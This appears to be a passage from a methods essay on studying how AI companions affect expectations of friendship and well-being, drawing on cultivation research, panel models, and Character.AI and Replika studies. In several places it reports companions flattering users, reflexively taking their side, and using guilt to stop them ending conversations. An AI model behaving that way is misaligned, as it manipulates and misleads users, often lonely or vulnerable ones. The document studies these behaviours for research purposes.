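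Anthropic used Clio to analyse about 4.5 million conversations for *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025). It classed 2.9% as emotional, a category that included coaching, counselling, relationship advice, companionship and romantic role-play. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab researchers studied ChatGPT for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). They used automated classifiers to look for signs such as loneliness, vulnerability and dependence in more than 3 million conversations, and surveyed over 4,000 users. Such signs were rare overall, but much more common among a small group of heavy users.

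These percentages count conversations, while Pew's finding that 20% of chatbot users turn to them for emotional support or advice counts people, so both can be right. If someone has 97 conversations about work in a month and three about a divorce, only 3% of their conversations are about the divorce, but they still count as one full user who seeks support. The share of people matters more for cultural effects, and so does how concentrated this use is among heavy users, which an average over all conversations hides. Claude's users may also be more likely than other chatbot users to write code and less likely to want a companion.

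Outsiders can't run a different classifier on the same conversations, so they have to trust the company's definitions and error rates. Errors matter a lot when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose that 1% of conversations are about companionship, and a classifier catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. The measured rate would be 1.8%, and more than half of the flagged conversations would be mistakes. The company also decides which accounts and months to include, and whether to publish at all. Companies could partly solve these problems by releasing their classifiers. Researchers could then run them on donated transcripts, read those chats with the donors' permission, and count the mistakes.

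### Why hours are not enough

Two people who each spend five hours a week with a companion may hear very different things. A study that recorded only whether people used a chatbot would have missed the difference Ibrahim and colleagues found between users of the affirming and neutral chatbots. Television researchers faced the same issue, so they recorded what programmes repeatedly showed as well as how much people watched.

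A log study should therefore code the messages that companions repeat. For the running example of the chatbot that is always awake and tends to agree, three codes would cover most of what matters:

- **Agreement.** When the user describes a quarrel, does the companion take the user's side without mentioning how the other person might see it?
- **Constant availability.** Does it tell the user that it is always there, or compare itself with friends who are busy?
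- **Discouragement from leaving.** When the user says goodnight, does it ask them to stay or try to make them feel guilty?

The coding should also include the opposite of each, such as suggesting that the user call a friend. Two people should code the same few hundred conversations separately before a model codes the rest. If they often disagree about what counts as taking sides, the definition is unclear, and using a model will not fix that.

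It helps to divide the number of times a companion sends a type of message by the number of times it could have done so. A companion that objects to 3 out of 10 goodbyes is clingier than one that objects to 10 out of 200, although the second objects more times in total. The total number of objections a person hears each month still matters as a measure of exposure.

Users' own impressions are a poor substitute for examining what companions say. Among Rainie and Husser's companion users, 35% said that their chatbot sometimes agreed with them too much, 27% that it sometimes wanted to keep them talking, and 6% that it sometimes discouraged them from talking to other people. But users may not notice agreement they enjoy, or may exaggerate these behaviours if they dislike AI. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) reports that more than a third of replies to 1,200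 goodbyes on popular companion apps used tactics such as guilt to keep the user there. The two studies cover different products, so the gap between their figures doesn't measure how much users overlook, and researchers have to analyse each product separately.

### Consent, minors and access to data

European data protection law gives people a right to a copy of their own data, and ChatGPT and Claude let users export their conversations, so researchers can collect donated chats without the companies' help. Consent is harder because the chats often include private details about other people. One respondent to the Elon survey writes to ChatGPT about arguments with a boyfriend over how often they should be intimate. The respondent can agree to share those chats, but the boyfriend hasn't agreed. Letting donors delete passages protects him but also removes the kind of conversation researchers most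 need. Some of the Character.AI donors had written about suicide and abuse, so researchers also need a plan for responding to such chats, which they may read weeks after they were written.

Teenagers are the hardest group to study. Researchers usually need a parent's permission, which excludes teenagers whose parents don't know about the companion, and those teenagers may have the most unusual relationships with it. Logs don't solve this problem, because Anthropic requires users of Claude to be adults and Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chat to under-18s in late 2025, so any teenagers still in the data appear under a false age. Anonymous surveys such as Gallup's are more likely to reach them, but rely on what they say.

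Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, researchers approved by a national regulator can also request non-public data from very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). Their research must concern systemic risks, which include serious harm to minors or to people's mental well-being. The detailed rules for applying took effect in October 2025.

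The law was written with social media in mind and only partly covers AI companions. It defines an online platform as a service that spreads its users' information to the public, and a private chat with an AI is not public. Chatbots inside a designated platform, such as Grok on X, are easier to include. ChatGPT might qualify as a search engine, since OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 120 million people a month used its search feature in the EU. Even then, it is debatable whether researchers could demand data about a conversation on loneliness. Most apps made for companionship are too small to be designated. Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users worldwide in 2025. Researchers studying norms would also have to present their work as a study of risk, which is awkward if they are equally interested in benefits.

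### A minimum exposure record

Whichever method researchers use, they should store the same five facts about each person, so that a study in 2031 can use data from 2026.

| | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Days of use in the past week and minutes on a typical day | 5 days, 40 minutes |
| Purpose | Every purpose, with how often, and not just the main one | Homework daily, feelings twice a week |
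| Content | How often the companion sent each coded message, out of the times it could have | Took the user's side in 8 of 10 quarrels |
| Product version | The product, the model and any instructions the user gave it | ChatGPT, default model, told to be blunt |
| Date | The days that the record covers | 1 to 7 March 2027 |

The version matters because companies change how their chatbots behave. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and withdrew it within days, so two people who used "ChatGPT" that month may have found that it treated them quite differently. Many users won't know which model they have, but researchers can often look it up if they have the correct date. They can't look up personal settings, and 28% of Elon's companion users had given their chatbot instructions about how to treat them.

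People who use no AI also need a dated record, because a blank could mean either that they don't use it or that nobody asked. Transcripts are expensive to collect, but researchers don't need them from everyone. They could ask a sample of 10,000 people how often they use AI, for what purpose and which product, and collect transcripts from a few hundred of them. They could then estimate what the other users probably heard from the transcripts of people who used the same product for the same purpose in the same month.

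## Comparing heavy and light users, the method of cultivation research

Once researchers know how much people use AI companions and what the companions tell them, the cheapest way to look for an effect is to compare heavy and light users in a single survey. Communication researchers have done this with television since the 1970s. George Gerbner, who led the early work at the University of Pennsylvania, called the method cultivation analysis because he thought television slowly cultivated a view of the world. His critics argued that heavy and light viewers differed mainly because of who they were rather than how much they watched, and the same objection applies to comparing heavy and light users of AI companions.

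### From programmes to a survey question

Gerbner's procedure began with the institutions that make the content. Three networks dominated American television in the 1970s, and each wanted the largest possible audience, so he expected their dramas to repeat the same few messages.

His team then coded the dramas. *Violence profile no. 11* (Gerbner, Gross and colleagues, 1980) covered 1,674 programmes from 1967 to 1979, usually one week's worth a year. Coders trained for about a month and counted any scene in which somebody hurt or killed a person or credibly threatened to, including in comedies and cartoons. Two pairs of coders watched each programme separately, and the team compared how often the pairs disagreed with how often they would have disagreed by guessing. If coders disagree about 10% of characters and guessing would produce 40% disagreement, the agreement coefficient is 1 − 10/40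 = 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

By the team's count, 64% of major characters and 30% of all characters on television between 1969 and 1976 committed or suffered violence. For the real world, the team used a figure from the 1970 Census, 0.32 violent crimes per 100 people. The team then asked people whether their chances of being involved in violence in any given week were about one in ten or about one in a hundred. The team called one in ten the "television answer" because it was closer to the world of television.

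Finally, they compared light and heavy viewers, usually defined as people who watched less than two hours a day and people who watched more than four. The cultivation differential is the percentage of heavy viewers who give the television answer minus the percentage of light viewers who do. If 52% of heavy viewers and 42% of light viewers choose the television answer, one in ten, the differential is +10 points.

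Potter (1994), in *Cultivation Theory and Research*, pointed out that both answers were wrong. One in ten is far below the television figure, and one in a hundred is above the real one. The real figure is a yearly rate, so the weekly chance was nearer one in 16,000. Somebody who thought the chance was one in a thousand would have had to choose one in a hundred. Potter recommended letting people give their own number, which also shows how far their estimates differ.

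Cultivation researchers distinguish first-order beliefs from second-order attitudes in people's answers. First-order beliefs are estimates of how common or likely something is, such as the chance of encountering violence. Second-order attitudes are broader judgements and feelings, such as whether strangers deserve trust. In the running example, asking how many people reply to a friend the same evening measures a first-order belief, and asking whether a good friend should do so measures a second-order attitude.

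Distinguishing fear of crime from perceived risk matters because the two don't always go together. Potter describes a study by Ogles and Sparks in which people rated 16 crimes for how afraid they were of becoming a victim and how likely they thought that was. The two sets of ratings shared only about a fifth of their variance, and the fear ratings usually gave stronger evidence of cultivation.

Second-order television answers are also harder to derive. Researchers can count the murders on television and compare the count with crime statistics, but they have to guess what lesson viewers draw from the murders. Crime dramas are violent, but the police usually catch the criminal, so a viewer might conclude that the world is safe.

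### Why often-seen examples come to mind

The consumer psychologist L. J. Shrum explained first-order beliefs by looking at how people answer surveys. As Bilandzic and Rössler (2004) describe this line of research in *Life according to television*, people rarely have a figure ready, so they make one up from whatever comes to mind easily, especially if they want to finish the interview. Somebody who has watched thousands of murders on television can easily think of one, and may take that ease as a sign that murders are common.

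In a 1998 experiment, Shrum, Robert Wyer and Thomas O'Guinn reminded some participants of television before asking for their estimates. Among them, the difference between heavy and light viewers disappeared, presumably because heavy viewers stopped relying on fictional examples. So some of the beliefs that surveys record as cultivated may be quick guesses that people correct when they consider the source.

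Surveys about AI companions should therefore ask how quickly most friends reply before asking how often people talk to a companion. The reverse order may remind heavy users to discount the companion when they answer the question about friends.

### Mainstreaming and resonance

Gerbner originally expected heavy viewers in every social group to give the television answer more often than light viewers. By 1980 his team had found that this difference varied widely between groups, and they named two patterns.

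In mainstreaming, heavy users from different social groups converge on similar views. Among people with low incomes, 84% of both light and heavy viewers thought their weekly chance of meeting violence was about one in ten. Among people with high incomes, 62% of light viewers thought so, but heavy viewers gave almost the same answers as people with low incomes.

Convergence can also lower agreement with the television answer. Non-white respondents were more likely than white respondents to say that other people are untrustworthy. Heavier viewing was associated with slightly less mistrust among non-white respondents (r = −0.10) and more mistrust among white respondents.

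Resonance is a stronger link between viewing and beliefs among people whose own lives match what they see on television. Gerbner and colleagues asked whether the elderly are more likely than any other age group to be victims of violent crime, a claim that was false. The differential between heavy and light viewers was −3 points among people under 30, +4 among those aged 30 to 54 and +13 among those over 55. Answers varied most with viewing among older people, who had the most reason to worry about the claim.

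An average over the whole population can miss both patterns. To look for mainstreaming, researchers have to check whether the gap between social groups is smaller among heavy users than among light users.

### What a correlation of 0.107 means

A 2021 meta-analysis of television research combined 3,842 effect sizes from 406 independent samples. The average correlation between viewing and cultivated beliefs was r = 0.107, and it had stayed roughly the same since the 1970s.

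Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in one measure that the other predicts. Here that is 0.107 × 0.107, or about 1%, so how much television somebody watches predicts very little about what that person believes.

The same figure looks larger when expressed as a difference between groups. Suppose half the population watches a lot of television and half watches little, and half of all respondents give the television answer. If the correlation between being in the heavy half and giving that answer is 0.107, about 55% of heavy viewers and 45% of light viewers give it. If 0.107 is instead the correlation with exact hours of viewing, the gap would be closer to 53% against 47%, because dividing people into halves discards information.

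A study needs about 680 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.107, so one ordinary survey is enough. Small samples are less reliable, partly because the meta-analysis found larger effects in them. That often happens when researchers don't publish small studies that found no effect, so the true average may be a little lower.

*Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) combined 460 effect sizes from 66 samples and found an average of r = 0.123. The link with beliefs was stronger for particular kinds of content than for social media use in general, whereas in television research it was stronger for overall viewing than for particular genres. One possible reason is that social media feeds differ more from person to person than television schedules did, so it is harder to tell from hours of use what someone saw.

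Hermann and colleagues also found weaker links in studies that measured active use. Talking to a companion is among the most active kinds of media use, so 0.123 may not apply to it.

### The dispute over controls

In 1980 the sociologists Michael Hughes and Paul Hirsch reanalysed the national surveys that Gerbner's team had used. Both found that the association between viewing and beliefs disappeared once they controlled for demographic characteristics, according to *Violence in Popular U.S. Prime Time TV Dramas* (Jamieson and Romer, 2014). They concluded that people with low incomes or little education watched more television and were also more mistrustful, which was enough to produce the correlation.

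Gerbner's team had controlled for such characteristics too, but mostly one at a time. That isn't enough, because several characteristics can each explain a small part of a correlation and together explain most of it. In the team's own data, the correlation between viewing and feeling alienated from society was 0.06 among people who had finished high school but not gone to college. Controlling for any one of eight characteristics, such as age, income or race, left it between 0.03 and 0.06. Controlling for all eight together reduced it to 0.01.

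Hirsch also found that people who never watched television were the most fearful and alienated of all. Gerbner's team had grouped them with people who watched a little. If non-viewers differ from light viewers, the differential depends on where researchers set the cutoffs between groups, and Potter found that these cutoffs varied from study to study. Heavy viewing started at six hours a day in one 1978 article but at four in other studies. When Potter grouped his own data in four different ways, he could get almost any result.

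Gerbner's team replied in 1981 with *A Curious Journey into the Scary World of Paul Hirsch*, and Hirsch responded with *Distinguishing Good Speculation from Bad Theory* (1981). Gerbner's team argued that "light" and "heavy" were only ever relative terms. Potter thought this missed the point, since nobody had asked for one fixed definition. Researchers can avoid the problem by reporting results at every level of use, or by showing that the results hold when the line between light and heavy use is drawn elsewhere.

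Their better reply concerned mainstreaming. They had already accepted that the overall association between viewing and alienation seemed to vanish under combined controls, but an overall association of zero can hide opposite associations in different groups. Among people with some college education, the correlation was 0.14 and stayed there after all eight controls. Other associations survived combined controls in the whole sample. For example, the correlation between viewing and an index of beliefs about crime fell from 0.16 to about 0.10.

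Hughes and Hirsch showed that much of the simple difference between heavy and light viewers exists because the two groups are different kinds of people to begin with, and that controlling for one characteristic at a time is not enough to rule this out. They did not show that television has no effect, because a control can remove part of a real effect if television influences the characteristic being controlled for. Gerbner's team, for example, controlled for newspaper reading, but television may lead people to read fewer newspapers.

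Gerbner's team established that researchers have to look within groups, but the pattern they found doesn't show that television brought the groups together. It could also come from who becomes a heavy viewer. A well-off person who watches five hours a day may be ill, out of work or afraid to go out, and may resemble poorer people for those reasons.

The more serious weakness is that mainstreaming and resonance together can explain almost any result. If viewing goes with more fear in an already fearful group, researchers can call it resonance, and if it goes with less fear, they can call it mainstreaming. Potter objected that Gerbner's team had explained the lower mistrust of non-white heavy viewers only after seeing it. He also found it absurd to imply that television, where about two thirds of major characters met violence, seemed peaceful compared with these viewers' real lives. Mainstreaming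 is testable only if researchers say beforehand which groups should converge, and towards what.

### Why five decades of similar results don't settle the cause

Combining 406 samples reduces random error, but it can't remove an error that all the studies share. Most cultivation studies surveyed people only once, so the same alternative explanations apply to nearly all of them.

Confounding is the obvious alternative explanation. In the invented example of companion use, loneliness alone produced a correlation of 0.11, about the same as the average in television research. If lonely people had watched more television and trusted others less in every decade since the 1970s, the correlation would have stayed stable for fifty years without television having any effect.

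Fear may also lead people to watch television, because frightened people stay at home. Gerbner's team followed a group of New Jersey schoolchildren for three years and found signs of influence in both directions. Or some people may give high estimates of everything, including how much television they watch and how much crime there is, a possibility Potter takes from a study by Rubin, Perse and Taylor. Usage logs would rule this out for AI companions.

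If television content caused the beliefs, people who watched the most crime drama should have the most distorted beliefs about crime. Bilandzic and Rössler reviewed nine studies that tested this, and in seven of them people who watched more crime drama were no more likely to hold such beliefs. In six of the nine, other genres were more closely linked to beliefs about crime than crime drama was.

Supporters of Gerbner can answer that he predicted this, because he thought the total amount of viewing mattered, not the choice of programme. But one would also expect it if total viewing mostly reflected how people live, such as whether they are at home all day.

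Jamieson and Romer compared years instead of heavy and light viewers. They coded violence in popular American dramas from 1972 to 2010 and compared it with the share of people who told Gallup they were afraid to walk alone at night near their home. In years when television was more violent than its long-term trend, fear was also higher than its trend, even after the researchers accounted for the crime rate. But television violence did not predict whether people thought local crime had risen. This fits a change in feelings without a change in first-order beliefs.

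This is better evidence than another cross-sectional survey, because the proportions of poor or anxious people in a country change little from one year to the next. But the study had data on fear for only 25 years, and something else could have changed in the same years. It also removed the long-term trends before comparing the two series. That is standard practice, but a slow cultural effect would be part of the trend, so the result concerns yearly ups and downs in fear and not gradual cultivation.

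### Is there a shared message in AI companions?

According to Bilandzic and Rössler, Gerbner used total viewing hours because he assumed that mass production made television content much the same everywhere, and that people watched at certain times of day without being selective about programmes. Critics doubted both assumptions even for television.

AI companions fit them much less well. A companion writes its replies for one person, who chooses the subject and often the character. One user might ask for blunt criticism and another for a devoted boyfriend.

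Traits that most companions have, whatever the conversation is about, might restore a shared message. They answer at any hour and need nothing in return. Many also tend to agree with the user. One reason is that companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that people are more likely to prefer an answer if it matches their own views. As a counterpart to Gerbner's study of institutions, researchers could examine the rules that companies publish for their models, the instructions they give to raters, and the figures they use to judge whether an update has succeeded.

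Researchers can check whether most companions tend to agree with users by sending the same 50 descriptions of quarrels to every popular product and counting how often each one simply takes the user's side. If every product did so in 70% to 80% of cases, time spent on personal conversations would be a reasonable measure of exposure to agreement. If the rates ranged from 20% to 90%, one person who described ten quarrels a month might get unqualified support twice and another nine times, so researchers would also have to account for which product each person used.

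A television drama shows the same murder to everybody, but a companion's answer depends on how the user tells the story. People who already think that friends should take their side may describe quarrels in a way that invites agreement, which would increase the agreement in their transcripts. Identical test conversations measure the product's tendency to agree separately from the user's influence, although users' beliefs may still affect which product they choose.

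A "companion answer" is harder to derive than a television answer. A television drama contains a population of characters, so researchers can compare the share who suffer violence with the share in real life. A companion offers a single relationship, and it is unclear what people learn from it. Someone whose companion always replies at once may come to think that most friends reply quickly, or may notice how slow friends are by comparison and guess that few of them do. Researchers who accept either result as evidence of cultivation will repeat the mistake Potter criticised, so they should commit to one prediction before they collect any answers.

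### From a coded message to a differential

Suppose a team wants to know whether companions make people expect friends to take their side. All the numbers are invented. The team codes 400 conversations about quarrels from donated transcripts, and in 300 of them (75%) the companion takes the user's side. In a diary study, real friends do this in 40% of cases. The difference is large enough to justify a survey question.

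The team asks 3,000 adults whether a good friend who hears about a quarrel should just take your side or also explain how the other person might see it. The companion answer is to take your side. Later in the questionnaire, the team asks them how often they talk to an AI about personal matters.

| Personal conversations with AI | People | Give the companion answer |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1,800 | 41% |
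| Less than once a week | 600 | 36% |
| 1 to 4 days a week | 400 | 42% |
| 5 or more days a week | 200 | 48% |

The cultivation differential is 48 − 36 = 12 points if light users are people who talk to an AI less than once a week. It is 8 points if the team also counts people who never talk to one. These non-users look like Hirsch's non-viewers, since they give the companion answer more often than light users do. The team should therefore publish all four rows and choose its definition of light use before seeing the results. In this example, it chose less than once a week.

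It then compares people of similar ages, because younger people use companions more and may also have different ideas about friendship.

| | Light users | Heavy users | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 44% of 300 | 50% of 150 | +6 |
| 40 and over | 28% of 300 | 42% of 50 | +14 |
| Everyone | 36% of 600 | 48% of 200 | +12 |

Three quarters of the heavy users are under 40, but only half of the light users are. If the light users had the same mix of ages as the heavy users, 40% of them would give the companion answer (0.75 × 44 + 0.25 × 28). The difference would then be 8 points, so age explains a third of the original 12. The margin of error is also about 8 points, so even this difference is uncertain. Loneliness, poor health or living alone might explain some or all of what remains.

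The table also shows the mainstreaming pattern, with the two age groups 16 points apart among light users and 8 points apart among heavy users. But only 50 of the heavy users are 40 or over, and the margin of error on that 8-point narrowing is about 18 points. To test for convergence, the team would need many more older heavy users and would probably have to recruit them specially.

From a few survey questions, the team has learned that the expectation is worth tracking, that older users may be the group to watch, and that people who never use AI need their own category. It still doesn't know whether talking to a companion changed anyone's expectations. Surveying the same people a year later would help answer that.

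The differential also can't reveal a change that reaches everybody. Gerbner raised the same problem with television. If the share giving the companion answer rose by ten points in every row of the first table by 2031, the differentials would stay the same. Researchers would see the change only by comparing the 2031 percentages with those from 2026.

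## Following the same people over months and years

A panel study questions or observes the same people repeatedly. This can help show whether companion use came before a change in someone's views, which a single survey can't do. If the team in the invented example surveyed its 3,000 adults again a year later, it could pick out those who at first didn't think a good friend should simply take their side, and check whether the ones who already talked to a companion back then were more likely to have adopted that view.

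Panels also need fewer people, because someone's earlier answer predicts much of their later one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.10 between users and non-users, a single survey needs about 1,570 people in each group. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.6, researchers who adjust for the earlier answer need about 1,000 per group.

### Cross-lagged models

Researchers often analyse panels with a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each person's answer in one wave (one round of the survey) from their answers in the wave before:

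Y₂ = a + bY₁ + cX₁ + e

Y is how strongly someone expects friends to take their side, X is how many days a week they talk to a companion, and the small numbers mark the wave. The coefficient b measures how far expectations carry over from one wave to the next. The cross-lagged effect, c, compares the later expectations of people who began with the same expectations but used companions to different degrees. The term a is a constant, and e is the variation the other terms don't account for. A matching equation with X and Y swapped estimates whether people with high expectations go on to use companions more.

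It is hard to find people who began with the same expectations, because one answer is an imperfect guide to what someone usually thinks. Suppose Ana's usual rating is 6 out of 7 and Ben's is 4, but both answer 5 in the first survey and return to their usual ratings in the second. If Ana uses a companion every day and Ben never does, the new gap in their answers looks like an effect of the companion.

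This can produce a sizeable false result. Suppose companions have no effect on anyone, stable differences between people make up two thirds of the variation in both use and expectations, these stable parts correlate at 0.5, and the rest is random. The cross-lagged model still gives a standardised c of 0.125, so people whose use is one standard deviation above average seem to expect 0.125 standard deviations more of their friends later. Two thirds is realistic. In a panel of adolescents, *Longitudinal associations between parent–child attachment and prosocial behaviour* reports that stable differences made up 65% to 71% of the variation in traits such as empathy and gratitude.

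The random-intercept version of the model avoids this error by estimating each person's usual level across all the waves, then applying the same equation to their departures from it. It tests whether Ana expects more than usual after a period of using the companion more than usual. In the invented data she doesn't, so the model correctly estimates c as 0. This version needs at least three waves.

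Lucas (2023), in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, recommends models of this kind over the plain cross-lagged panel model. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* disagrees. Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, reports the main objection, which is that many psychological theories are about longer-lasting differences between people.

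That objection matters for slow cultural effects. If a companion had raised Ana's expectations from 4 to 6 in the two years before the panel began, the random-intercept model would treat 6 as her usual level and remove it. A result of zero over 12 months is therefore weak evidence against changes that happened earlier or that take many years. Rohrer and Murayama (2023) advise researchers to define the effect they want to estimate before choosing a model. For norms, that effect is probably the lasting change after somebody starts using a companion, so the panel should recruit people before they start.

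Both models also subtract the average of each wave, so, like the cultivation differential, they can't reveal a change that reaches everybody.

### Loneliness and chatbots in four countries

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults four times over 12 months, at four-month intervals. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one survey, half of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. They reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as regular conversation or advice on life decisions. Between 26% and 30% had done so in each survey.

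The researchers measured loneliness with one question about how emotionally isolated people had felt and a broader measure of their general sense of social connection. People who felt more isolated or less connected tended to use chatbots more four months later. Increased chatbot use also predicted more emotional isolation four months later, but it did not significantly predict a weaker sense of connection.

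Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that social connection is a more stable trait, and she wouldn't expect chatbots to reshape somebody's whole self-image. If she is right, a year may be long enough to detect a change in feelings but too short to detect one in settled beliefs. Expectations of friendship are probably more like settled beliefs, so a 12-month panel could easily miss an effect on them.

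The split could also come from the measurements. Answers to a single question usually contain more random error than a broader measure does, so adjusting for earlier isolation removes less of the difference between people who are usually lonely and people who aren't. Some of the remaining difference could then look like an effect of chatbots. The broader measure would allow a better adjustment, and the apparent effect would disappear. This problem affects the random-intercept model less, but only if people's usual levels are constant.

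Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. The result that holds on both measures is that lonely people turn to chatbots. This probably explains at least part of the link between companion use and loneliness in one-off surveys.

### A year with Character.AI users

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), who had collected donated chats from Character.AI users, surveyed their participants again. On average 362.5 days after the first survey, 439 of the original 1,182 answered the second. The researchers measured well-being with six questions on topics such as life satisfaction and loneliness. They also measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them.

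They concluded that sustained use predicted lower well-being, and that these links were "mainly explained by lower in-person social interaction". The table gives their standardised coefficients for intensity of use. The results for companionship and confiding were similar.

| Link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Use in the first survey and use in the second | 0.42 |
| Use in the first survey and well-being in the second | −0.03 (not significant) |
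| Use and well-being, both in the second survey | −0.08 |
| Use and time with people in person, both in the second survey | −0.17 |
| Time with people in person and well-being, both in the second survey | 0.14 |

Well-being is significantly linked only to things people reported on the same day. Earlier use predicts later well-being mostly because heavy users tend to remain heavy users, and heavy users in the second survey felt worse at the time. Adding this indirect link to the direct one gives about −0.06 (−0.03 + 0.42 × −0.08). The researchers couldn't fit a random-intercept model with only two waves, and the invented example produced a coefficient twice that size from companions that had no effect.

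The path through human contact is weaker still. Multiplying its two links gives −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02, and a link of −0.06 between use and well-being remains after accounting for contact. Human contact therefore explains less than a third of the association. Zhang and colleagues call it the main explanation because the remaining −0.06 narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), but that does not make it zero.

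They also asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so nobody knows whether it had fallen. Someone who has just moved to a new city might see few people, chat with characters in the evening and feel low without the chatbot causing any of it. The model also doesn't adjust time with people for earlier well-being, so depression in the first year could explain both the chatting and seeing few people.

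Properly testing whether AI companions lower well-being by displacing human contact would take at least three survey waves, with a question about that contact in each. If they do, heavier use in the first wave should predict a fall in contact by the second, and that fall should predict lower well-being by the third.

### One year before and after Replika

Researchers can also build a panel from records that people left for other reasons. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in the main Reddit forum for Replika. They collected everything each person had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post in any Replika forum.

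The researchers compared the Replika users with people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, people who posted about Alexa or Google Assistant, and people who posted about films or cute animals but not about AI. The last group had no first post about AI, so the researchers assigned them dates with the same distribution as the Replika users' dates.

They then matched the groups using a propensity score, the estimated probability that someone with given characteristics is a Replika user. They calculated it from how often people posted, which words they used, and how often their posts showed signs of loneliness, depression or grief. They sorted everyone into 100 bands by score, discarded bands with fewer than five people from either group, and compared Replika users only with other people in the same band. That left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each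 comparison group.

Matching reduced the largest difference between the groups on any characteristic from 0.42 to 0.23 standard deviations. That is under the usual limit of 0.25, but larger than the effect of 0.20 on satisfaction in the three-week trial. The researchers therefore added a difference-in-differences analysis, which removes any difference between the groups that stays constant over time.

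To measure loneliness, they trained a classifier on posts from a forum for lonely people and used it to estimate what share of each person's posts expressed loneliness. They did the same for depression and suicidal thoughts. The classifiers were right about 90% of the time on test posts. They also counted words from standard lists, including words that indicate a focus on other people. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more each measure rose among Replika users than in each comparison group.

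| Change in posts | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with people who didn't post about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |
| Focus on other people | +0.48 | +0.74 | +0.76 |

The first three rows suggest harm. The researchers regard the last row as a possible benefit, along with a more positive tone in words related to grief. The change in tone appeared when Replika users were compared with the two groups who used other AI products, but not with the third group. Other results depended heavily on the comparison group. Replika users posted more often over time than voice assistant users did, but less often than the other two groups.

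Some of the rise in both loneliness and focus on other people may come from people starting to write about Replika. Each person's "after" period begins with a post in a Replika forum, and Yuan and colleagues don't describe removing posts in those forums from the analysis. Somebody who writes that their Replika got them through a lonely winter could add to both measures without feeling any lonelier. Repeating the analysis without the Replika forums would test this.

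Matching can't account for causes that people never wrote about. According to Aalto University's summary of the study, *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, interviewed users often said they had turned to companions in periods of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. Suppose two men have written similar posts for a year, and then one man's wife dies and he downloads Replika a month later. His posts would have become sadder even without Replika. Difference-in-differences doesn't help, because the bereavement affects only one of the men. The researchers plotted the groups' earlier trends and saw no systematic divergence, but smoothed averages over a year could easily hide events in the final weeks.

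The dates are uncertain too, because a person's first post about Replika may come months after they started using it. People who tried it and lost interest probably never wrote "my Replika". In February 2023 Replika's maker abruptly removed erotic role-play, which distressed many users, and some may have joined the forum for that reason. The rises are large enough to justify concern about this group, but Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causation.

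### How panels go wrong

Dropout is the most common problem. In the Character.AI study, 63% of participants didn't return for the second survey, mostly because they were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers recruited them. People with lower well-being were more likely to return, and heavy users were less likely to. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 among everyone in the first survey and 4.41 among those who answered the second. Some of that apparent fall must come from the change in who answered.

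Dropout can also make companions appear to have an effect when they have none. Suppose companions don't affect happiness, and a year later 50 of 100 heavy users and 50 of 100 light users are unhappy. Light users answer the second survey at the same rate whether or not they are happy, but 20 of the 50 unhappy heavy users answer and only 10 of the 50 happy ones do. Among those who answer, 67% of heavy users are unhappy, compared with 50% of light users.

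Zhang and colleagues corrected for dropout with a selection model, as they had for donated chats. This time they improved it by adding well-being, use and the number of tasks people had completed on Prolific. The number of tasks is useful because it predicts who returns but probably has little to do with how companions affect people. However, no correction based on the first survey can account for what happened afterwards. If people who found a partner lost interest in both Character.AI and surveys about it, the study missed some of the best outcomes.

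A random-intercept model needs at least three survey waves, and *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* cites work showing that it can be unstable with fewer than four in small samples. The best gap between waves depends on how quickly the effect changes. If an effect on mood halves every month, only a sixteenth of it remains after four months, and a yearly survey will miss it. Expectations may change so slowly that monthly surveys would record mostly noise. Uneven gaps also blur the estimate. In the Character.AI study, the gap had a standard deviation of 88 days, so roughly a third of participants probably answered less than nine months or more than fifteen months after the first survey.

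Companies change their products while a study is running. The first Character.AI survey ran from September 2024 to September 2025, so participants may have started with quite different chatbots, and the researchers had no access to the company's record of updates. Repeating the same test conversations every month would reveal at least some of the changes.

Life events are harder to account for because they change people's chatbot use and their feelings at about the same time. The random-intercept model removes stable differences such as a shy personality, but not the effects of a redundancy or a divorce. Folk and Dunn asked about events such as breakups, new relationships and moving house. Breakups tended to precede a weaker sense of connection but not heavier chatbot use, which is some reassurance that breakups don't explain their results. Asking for the month of each event would help, because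 otherwise researchers can't tell whether the breakup or the chatbot use came first within a four-month window.

### A panel designed to measure norms

All three studies measured how people felt, and none asked what they expected of friends or what they thought other people expected. A panel on norms could look like this:

| Feature | Specification |
|---|---|
| People | 4,500 adults drawn at random from the population, most of whom don't yet discuss personal matters with AI |
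| Timing | Every six months for five years |
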